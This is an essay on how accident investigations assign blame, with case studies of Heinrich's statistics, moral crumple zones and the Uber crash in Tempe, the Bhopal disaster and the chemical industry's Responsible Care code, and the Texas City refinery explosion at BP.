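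About two thirds of the recommendations that survey respondents chose were ones safety specialists class as medium or strong. Earlier research cited by Lea and colleagues found that real hospital investigations overwhelmingly produce weak ones, such as reminders, rewritten policies and retraining. The survey respondents picked from a ready-made list and didn't have to pay for anything on it. Cost and authority probably do more than bias to keep real recommendations aimed at individuals.

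### How Heinrich got to 88 per cent

Investigators also learn from statistics which explanations are normal. The most influential statistic in industrial safety came from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurance company Travelers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he reported that unsafe acts by people caused 88% of industrial accidents, unsafe mechanical or physical conditions caused 10%, and 2% were unpreventable.

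Heinrich sorted 75,000 accident cases, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He assigned each one to either an unsafe act or an unsafe condition, never both. But many accidents involve both, as when a tired worker reaches into a press that has no guard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 accidents in 100 involve both, 5 involve only an act and 10 only a condition. A clerk who picks the act whenever there is one will report that acts cause 90% of accidents, while a clerk who reads the same files but picks the condition whenever there is one will report that conditions cause 95%.

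Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, objected that supervisors had written many of the underlying reports. A supervisor who blamed the equipment or the pace of work might be blaming himself or his employer. Manuele also noted that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can reclassify the accidents. The 88% therefore reflects how companies and their insurers classified accidents in the 1920s, not how many accidents better machines would have prevented.

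Heinrich wrote that no safety programme was complete unless it also dealt with physical hazards, however strongly the statistics pointed to personal faults. His number became better known than this advice, and similar claims are still common. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, told a Senate committee that 36,560 people had died on American highways in 2018 and that most of these deaths "can be directly linked to human error". That may be true, but the design of the road or the car could also have contributed to the same deaths.

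### What a company gains when one person is at fault

In nineteenth-century America, an employer could usually defeat an injured worker's claim by showing that the worker's carelessness had contributed to the injury, or that a fellow worker had caused it. Blaming an individual could therefore save the employer the full amount of the claim. From the 1910s, most states introduced workers' compensation, which pays for injuries regardless of fault and so removed much of the financial advantage of blaming a worker.

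Blaming an employee can help a company resist punitive damages or a criminal charge, because a court usually needs evidence of something worse than one employee's lapse for either. It does not end a claim for compensation, since an employer generally has to compensate a stranger whom an employee injures through negligence at work. Blaming the employee also limits what the company has to fix. It can deal with a careless operator by dismissing one person, whereas a faulty design affects every machine of the same kind, as the Chernobyl reactor's did.

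A company gains most from blaming the operator when the operator is a customer, because it is not liable for a customer's negligence and can often use that negligence to reduce what it owes. This gives carmakers that sell partly automated cars a financial reason, in addition to better ones, to insist that the driver stays in charge. In 2015 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", and in the same statement said that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

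### The moral crumple zone

Musk's remark appears in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can protect the technology by absorbing the blame. The operator becomes a moral crumple zone when people hold them responsible for a failure they had only limited control over, and the system keeps its reputation. Elish wrote that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

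One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots let the aircraft stall. Elish traced the blame on the pilots partly to certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. But research had long shown that people lose skill and attention when a machine does most of the flying, and that they are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so under the rules only the pilot can have failed.

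Elish did not think this happens in every automated system. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, because the machine indicated it had delivered no dose. The story also reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had found a software fault. According to Elish, moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident is public at once and the operator could apparently have stopped it.

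### The Uber test car in Arizona

Both conditions held in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road outside a crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

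The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which lets readers reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph under software control | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, but never identifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
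| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, so that an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because it can no longer avoid the collision | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

Records showed that the driver's phone had streamed a television show for the whole trip, against company rules and Arizona law. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip and, on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice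 Herzberg and start to respond in time.

Uber had made that driver the last safeguard after weakening several others. The software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect this. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber also delayed braking by one second to prevent false alarms and give the driver time to act.

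The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched it off during self-driving because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and its braking avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a second employee, who recorded notable events on a laptop. Uber gave that job to the driver as well, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people. The change removed a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the television show. It left one person watching a machine that nearly always worked, and the NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor" at this task. Psychologists call the resulting loss of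 attention automation complacency, and it gets worse as the machine gets more reliable.

Uber could have checked whether drivers were using their phones, because every car had a camera pointed at the driver. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the driver in the accident. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

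The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people. It had a list of core values, but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB concluded that the unit's safety culture was inadequate and that this had contributed to the driver's long distraction.

Yet the board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause", and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Street design played some part in Herzberg's choice too. Signs forbade people to cross there, but a decorative brick pattern on the median looked like a path to the spot. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

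Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog (2019) reported. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish wrote about the crash before most of these facts were public, when it still seemed possible that the driver had been looking at the control tablet. The phone records make the case a less clear example of a moral crumple zone, because the driver had enough control to prevent the death and gave it up. The idea fits the penalties better, since the NTSB found that Uber's decisions had helped cause the crash, but only the driver was prosecuted. Some of that difference comes from the law. The NTSB does not assign fault, and courts may not use its reports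 as evidence in claims for damages. A prosecutor has to prove a crime, which is easier against one person on video than against a company whose decisions were spread over many meetings.

Uber's actions after the crash are the best evidence of how much control it had beforehand. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had put two people back in each car, installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, and solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. It also simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

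### When blaming the system excuses everyone

Some operators are reckless, so an investigator who always shifts the blame to people higher up is as lazy as one who stops at the operator. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume in general that operators act in good faith and use their best judgement, but a driver who watches television on a public road is doing neither. A just culture punishes that kind of conduct, and Uber's rules allowed the company to do so.

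One way to tell whether an operator was reckless or trapped by the situation is to ask whether other trained people in the same position would have done the same. Crews at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse made the same mistake, which pointed to their training. In Tempe the answer is mixed. Most drivers may have obeyed the phone rule, but 18 violations found through infrequent checks suggest that Uber had a problem it could not solve by dismissing people one at a time. The evidence supports both punishing the driver and faulting the company.

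A more serious objection is that saying "the system failed" can leave nobody accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Elish cites her account of the Therac-25, in which so many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it became hard to see the key individuals' responsibility. Large organisations can exploit this. Uber described the move to a single driver as an operational decision, a phrase that doesn't identify who made it.

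However, investigators who find an organisational failure can still examine the individual decisions behind it. Somebody at Uber approved taking the second person out of the car, and somebody accepted a one-second delay in braking. The head of operations ran the tests and also held the duties of a safety manager. As with drivers, investigators can ask what each of these people knew, what alternatives they had and who could have overruled them. The biases measured by Fischhoff and by Baron and Hershey apply here too, so managers deserve the same protection from hindsight as operators, though managers usually had more time to think.

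### Silbey's objection to talk of safety culture

The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that the idea of safety culture seems to direct attention to the organisation but often directs it back to the workers. She reviewed how researchers and the press used the term and found three meanings. Some writers treat culture as attitudes that cause people to behave safely or unsafely. Others treat it as something managers can engineer. A third group, including Silbey, sees it as something that emerges from how people deal with one another and nobody can install.

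Researchers who hold either of the first two views tend to measure culture through the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority. A company trying to improve its culture may then survey its operators, judge their attitudes inadequate and send them on a course. Silbey thought this approach left out conflicts of interest and inequalities of power. The word "shared", which appears in most definitions of safety culture, including the one used here, can lead to the same mistake. Uber's drivers spent part of their first week of training learning the company's values, but the company decided how many of them would sit in each car.

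The Tempe report shows that the term "safety culture" can also direct attention to management. The NTSB used "inadequate safety culture" to connect a driver's phone use to Uber's lack of a safety plan and its staffing decisions. Uber's response addressed both drivers and the organisation. It had each driver individually acknowledge the phone policy and sent reports of drivers' lapses to supervisors, but it also created a safety department independent of the engineers and let any employee request a halt to testing. The board's one recommendation to Uber was to finish building a system for managing safety across the organisation. Uber expected that to take four to five years, whereas its new training course for drivers took about three weeks.

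## How the chemical industry's safety code worked without penalties after Bhopal

After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, chemical industry associations in Canada and then the United States adopted a safety code for all their members. In the code's first decade, the American association never expelled a member for breaking it, so its record shows what a safety promise can achieve without penalties. Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, promoted the code while maintaining that a saboteur had caused the leak.

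### The tank and its safeguards

The plant made a pesticide from methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the authorities first approved the plant only to mix pesticides from ingredients made elsewhere. Competition led the company to make the ingredients on site as well, which was more dangerous. By 1984 demand had fallen and the plant was running at a quarter of capacity. In July its managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale.

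Late on 2 December, about a tonne of water got into a tank holding some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate. The reaction heated the tank and raised the pressure until, around 1 a.m., a safety valve gave way and gas poured out over the slums beside the plant.

The plant had several safeguards that should have prevented or reduced such a release. Two articles describe the condition of these safeguards that night: Macleod's *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014), written for a bulletin of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, and *Bhopal*, written by a former Union Carbide employee for the oil industry magazine JPT.

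| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Storage limit | Keep the tank less than half full, so that less could escape | Tank about 70% full by one account, over 80% by the other |
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold, to slow any reaction | Off for months |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Accounts differ on whether it was running, but the gas probably came four to five times faster than it could handle |
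| Flare | Burn any gas that got past the scrubber | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water spray | Contain a leak near the ground | Could not reach the top of the vent stack |

Macleod blamed a series of cost cuts, ending with a 1983 programme that reduced staffing, maintenance and training. The article in JPT gives a different reason for one of the failures. Managers turned off the refrigeration because its pump kept leaking and they thought the plant would be safer without it. The article also suggests that different people may have disabled different safeguards at different times, each trusting the remaining safeguards to work, and that perhaps nobody knew they were all out of action.

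Union Carbide audited the plant's safety in 1982 but did not follow up its own recommendations. Before the disaster, union leaders who raised safety concerns lost their jobs, and a local journalist, Raj Keswani, wrote repeatedly about the danger. The plant had no alarm or emergency plan for the surrounding city. Macleod thought many people might have lived if they had known to stay indoors with a wet cloth over the nose and mouth.

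Estimates of the death toll depend on who counted and over what period. The Indian government put it at 2,660 in its claim against Union Carbide, according to the Supreme Court of India (1989). The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, according to *Bhopal disaster*, an archived encyclopedia article. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* (2023) reported 5,295 from official records. Broughton cited estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The later deaths are especially hard to count because many survivors left the city and researchers lost track of them.

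### The claim that a worker did it

When Union Carbide presented its findings in March 1985, it said that somebody might have put the water in deliberately, but it did not accuse anyone. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, said "I can't impute malice here at all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. The Indian government later sued for $3 billion. In its December 1986 reply, the company blamed sabotage by disgruntled employees (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

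The fullest version came from Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that Union Carbide had hired. Kalelkar (1988), in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, a London conference paper, argued that a worker had intentionally put water into the tank. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* disputes this account, which it summarises as saying that a disgruntled off-duty employee removed a pressure gauge, attached a hose in its place and ran water into the tank to spoil a batch of chemicals, not to kill anyone. CrimeTalk also objected to calling Kalelkar independent, since he had belonged to the team that Union Carbide organised.

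Macleod listed as evidence for sabotage a missing gauge, a hose left running, signs that someone had altered the log sheets, a commotion during a tea break and some employees' unhappiness. This evidence is circumstantial, and everyone on shift that night disputed the conclusion.

Kalelkar's case also depended on ruling out an accident. The Indian government's scientists had concluded that workers washing out a filter more than a hundred metres away failed to insert a metal plate to block the pipe, and that the water reached the tank through a shared vent line. The water would have had to climb 7 metres and run along another 150. Critics say that the water pressure was too low, that closed valves stood in the way, and that investigators found no water when they drilled into the line two months later. The JPT article describes the route as physically impossible. Macleod was less sure, because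 nobody knows which valves were open, and the heat of the reaction could have cleared the line of water.

Even if the water did not come through the vent line, it may have entered the tank by accident. The tank had not been holding pressure, so a worker might have tried to connect a nitrogen hose and connected a water hose by mistake. Union Carbide rejected this explanation because the lines had different colours, labels and nozzle sizes. Macleod replied that fuel nozzles differ too, yet about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars. A missing gauge and a hose nearby would fit this mistake about as well as they fit sabotage.

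Varadarajan, the Indian scientist who led the government's investigation, raised another objection to the sabotage theory in the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. The plant's safety manuals did not mention the danger of mixing water with the stored chemical, and he wondered how a saboteur would have known more than the company's engineers. Kalelkar's version partly answers this, because a man who only wanted to ruin a batch would not have needed to know how dangerous adding water was. But if workers did not know the danger, it is also more likely that one of them added the water by mistake, and the company was responsible for what its manuals left out.

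Union Carbide never publicly named the man. The company wrote on its website, as quoted in Business Standard's *Don't blame us*, that the Indian authorities knew very well who he was. It settled the government's claim for $470 million in 1989. Macleod concluded that it is now too late to be sure how the water got in.

Blaming a saboteur helps a company more than blaming a careless operator, because the company can argue, as Union Carbide did, that no safety system can stop a determined person. But the safeguards at Bhopal, including a flare to burn escaping gas, were there to deal with a leak whoever caused it. The JPT article accepted the sabotage explanation and still put most of the blame on the failure to run the plant as its designers intended. According to the article, the safeguards probably could not have coped with so much water even in working order. If so, the plant was storing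 more of the chemical than it could control, which was also a management decision. In 2010 an Indian court convicted eight former executives of the Indian subsidiary, one of them already dead, of causing death by negligence.

Union Carbide later attributed the leak to "deliberate sabotage" in a statement that also described its work on the industry's new code, Responsible Care, "to prevent any future events". The two claims fit together badly because the code covers emergency preparedness and process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and releases), which matter most if the disaster had organisational causes.

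### What members promised and who checked

Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American version dates from October 1989, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council) required every member to join.

Members accepted ten principles, such as making health, safety and the environment a priority in planning, and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and customers' handling of products. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pointed out that these codes required activities rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no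 amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. An association publication said that companies "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they kept reporting progress. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the code. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of penalties was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

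With no penalties to impose, the industry relied on embarrassment to enforce its safety code. Chief executives met regularly, and those from leading companies could press the laggards to improve. This pressure stayed within the industry, so customers and people living near a plant could not tell from a company's membership whether it had made much progress.

The association was open about wanting a better image. It said the code was meant partly to help members with the "demonstration of their improvements to critical public audiences". It reported that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

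Givel (2007) gives a harsher reading in *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care*, which draws on previously confidential documents from the association. According to two economists who later studied the code, he argued that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Basta, who defended the code in the trade press, conceded that it might have started as a defensive move but thought its later development remarkable.

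An industry that fears for its reputation has a reason to prevent another Bhopal. But King and Lenox pointed out that it can also protect its reputation by changing public opinion without changing its plants. Researchers therefore had to measure whether the plants had changed.

### Whether members polluted less

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treats smaller spills as emergencies, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

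Members' scores improved more slowly than those of similar non-members. At the firm level, the gap was small, at 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that the code did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

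They also compared the years before and after the code began. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. One possible explanation is that the code directed public attention towards companies outside it.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes this kind of comparison difficult. If firms that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join, members would have lagged even if the code was helping them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins as a whole, often for reasons unrelated to a particular plant. In their hypothetical example, pressure on Dow Chemical in New Jersey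 might lead it to join, bringing its Louisiana plant under the code without otherwise affecting pollution there. They used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict membership, and then estimated how membership affected pollution at the plant in question.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members lost nearly four years of progress. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and increases of 7 to 9% in some calculations of air pollution per employee. The method also assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another.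 If it does, the characteristics of the company's other plants could directly affect a plant's pollution.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that the code prevented 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

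That figure depends heavily on the method. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reported that members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The benefit appears only after adjusting for the kinds of plants members owned.

| How the researchers compared the plants | Accidents at members' plants, per 100 plants a year |
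|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 0.47 more |
| Matching members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics | 0.66 fewer |
| Using regulatory pressure over pollution to allow for the choice to join | 2.99 fewer |

The calculation behind the largest figure relies on American pollution law. Companies that mostly emit pollutants the law already forces them to cut are more likely to join the code, because its promise to reduce pollution costs them little extra. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that this legal pressure has no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that cleans waste gas does little to prevent explosions or falls. If they are right, differences in accidents between companies under more and less of this pressure come from the code.

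The argument is reasonable, but the estimates are imprecise. The main result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. The researchers estimated that, without the code, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. They estimated a higher rate, 6.70, for just the accidents that involved process safety or breaches related to the code. Those accidents are a subset of the total, so at least one of the figures is far from accurate. The matching result implies a smaller cut of roughly 30%, but it accounts only for the differences between plants that the researchers could record.

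The code probably reduced accidents, but by much less than 69%. The study cannot show whether it made a disaster like Bhopal less likely, because nearly all of the 304 accidents it covers were far smaller.

### Why the results differ

Both studies by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cover the American chemical industry from 1988 to 2001, so the difference in their results does not come from the period or the country. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explained it by what each improvement costs and who benefits. Preventing an accident saves a company money on insurance and liability, and much of the work is finding errors, correcting them and getting managers to care. Workers help because they are the ones in danger. A code that makes a chief executive sign a safety report and explain it to other chief executives can be enough to direct attention to a problem the company already had reasons to solve.

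Cutting pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a process. Several of the chemicals in the government's reports were not regulated, so a company could legally keep releasing them, and the people who breathed them had little effect on its profits. The code called for companies to spend money on pollution cuts that brought them little return, and nobody punished those that did not.

The difference may also come partly from how companies report. King and Lenox noted that members might record their emissions more carefully than non-members, and so look dirtier than they were. If joining made a company count more carefully, its reported pollution would rise even if its real pollution did not. An accident that kills someone or puts three people in hospital is much harder to overlook than emissions. But the change in reporting would have to be large to hide a real reduction in pollution.

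On this evidence, people who call Responsible Care public relations are largely right about pollution but largely wrong about accidents. The members' sincerity does not explain the difference, since the same executives made both promises at the same time. Although the association imposed no penalties, the code worked on accidents while government inspectors, courts and insurers still did, making accidents much more expensive than legal emissions.

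### Who joins a code that nobody enforces

A weakly enforced code can attract companies with poor records, a problem economists call adverse selection. These companies gain a lot from membership because they can point to the code after an accident or when a regulator contacts them. Companies with good records gain less and may not want to be associated with the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguished adverse selection from moral hazard, in which companies join and then make less effort because nobody can see what they do.

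Suppose a hypothetical industry has 100 clean firms and 100 dirty ones, and 30 of the clean firms and 60 of the dirty ones join. Since 60 of the 90 members are dirty, an outsider who learns that a firm has joined should raise their estimate of the chance that it is dirty from 50% to 67%. Membership would be a warning sign even though the code had done no harm.

King and Lenox found that in 1990, after allowing for size and how well known firms were, those that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the trade association behind the code. So were firms in dirtier lines of business. But most of these companies had not chosen the code, because they already belonged to the association, founded in 1872, when it made the code compulsory. They may have joined for its lobbying. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test because they knew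 about the code beforehand. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, though the relationship was weaker.

Adverse selection is one possible explanation, but a company with a poor record also has the most to learn from the association's workshops. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations, as one might expect under adverse selection. The members' slower improvement is harder to reconcile with the idea that they joined to learn.

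### What outside certification changed

The association eventually accepted part of this criticism. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, Yosie replied for the industry that the association had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme that outsiders would verify. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that from 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent third party. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, citing a federal report, writes that his research with Lenox helped bring about the change.

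Certification meant that a company could no longer rely only on its own word that it was following the code. This addresses moral hazard, because an auditor can find out whether a procedure exists and whether staff use it. It should also make membership less attractive to companies that want the name without doing the work. But auditors certify how a company manages its safety and environmental work, which does not guarantee that its emissions fall. The findings above on pollution and accidents end in 2001 or earlier, so they are not evidence for or against the certified version of the code.

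While the association was bringing in auditors, it also removed other outsiders, abolishing its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and closing the panel's successor in 2006, according to The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a critic's personal website. Auditors could tell a company whether it was meeting the code, but judging whether the code demanded enough was not their job.

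## How low injury rates hid the danger at BP

BP, like many other companies, used injury rates to judge whether safety was improving at its American refineries. Managers can lower this rate honestly while their plant becomes more likely to explode. This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion killed 15 people on 23 March 2005.

### What the injury rate measures

The recordable injury rate counts work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, and adjusts for the number of hours people worked:

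rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of injuries per 100 workers. A hypothetical refinery whose 2,000 employees work 4 million hours and suffer 20 injuries in a year has a rate of 20 × 200,000 / 4,000,000, or 1.0.

Suppose the managers persuade everyone to wear gloves and hold the handrails, and injuries fall to 14, which lowers the rate to 0.7. Suppose they also postpone repairs, which makes an explosion 20 times more likely, raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 50. In 49 years out of 50 there will still be no explosion, and the managers can truthfully report that the injury rate fell by 30%.

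The official American injury rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death as one injury, so a death raised the rate no more than a cut that needed stitches.

### The overfilled tower

After a month of maintenance, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for high-octane petrol. A 170-foot tower in the unit used heat to separate light liquids from heavy ones. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. They had probably misunderstood one another about which storage tanks were full.

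The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid and a falling level, when the actual level was 158 feet.

The operator in the control room believed the gauge because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm that should have warned him was broken. Workers could not check the level by eye because the glass panel had been too dirty to read for years. Another alarm had gone off during the night and stayed on, but crews routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it. The operator's computer showed the liquid entering and leaving the unit on separate screens. Supervisors knew the gauge needed repair but had put the work off until after the startup because the schedule left too little time.

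The operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and usually slept five or six hours a night. Two colleagues had worked 33 and 37 days in a row. The operator was running two other units as well, and the only supervisor on his shift who knew this unit had left for a family emergency.

At 1:14 p.m. the tower overflowed. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a system from the 1950s. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. None of the 15 was needed for the startup. In 2002 BP engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

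### The warnings and the "best ever" record

In 2002 a new site director thought the Texas City refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which warned of a major accident. Executives in London also saw the study. A follow-up study blamed the refinery's condition on a decade of cuts, including a 41% fall in maintenance spending between 1992 and 1999. BP took over the refinery in 1999, when it merged with the American company Amoco, and told its refineries to cut costs by another 25%. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target.

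Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Three workers died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. Late that year, executives asked for a further 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The head of the refinery objected and got less than half of the cut restored.

He had also hired the Telos Group, a consulting firm, to find out what was wrong with the refinery's safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors. In January 2005 it reported that pressure for production and understaffing were major causes of accidents, and that it had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The consultants explained that an injury counted against the manager in charge,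 while neglected equipment might not fail until someone else had taken over. The survey described the refinery's main problems two months before the explosion, though such surveys may not predict accidents in general.

On 15 March 2005 the refinery's business plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". He seems to have meant it, since he had accepted the survey's findings and taken responsibility for them, and injury rates had improved.

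The vice president responsible for safety at BP's refineries told investigators that senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004. It made up 10% of the bonus, while cost-control targets made up 50%.

### BP's account and the evidence against it

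BP's interim report, published on 17 May 2005, named four "critical factors" behind the explosion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). The company also said it would discipline supervisors and workers who had run the unit, with penalties up to dismissal. In its final report that December, BP stood by its claim that personnel failures had played a major role, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The report also identified underlying causes in the company's systems and recommended corrections, but BP stressed that the explosion would not have happened if staff had followed the procedures.

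That was probably true, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that hardly anyone followed them. Computer records covered 19 startups of the tower since April 2000, including the last one, and the crew kept both the level and the pressure within the limits in only one of them. Operators deliberately kept the level high because too little liquid could damage a furnace, and nobody had taught them that too much was also dangerous. Managers had the records but did not review them. They certified the written procedure as up to date every year, though it did not cover problems that kept recurring. The crew on 23 March did roughly what other crews had done, which suggests that the refinery's management was more responsible than these particular operators.

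Some people had still done things that a company with a just culture could reasonably punish. One supervisor signed a form stating that his staff had tested the control valves, although he knew one did not work. He also initialled alarm checks that technicians had not finished.

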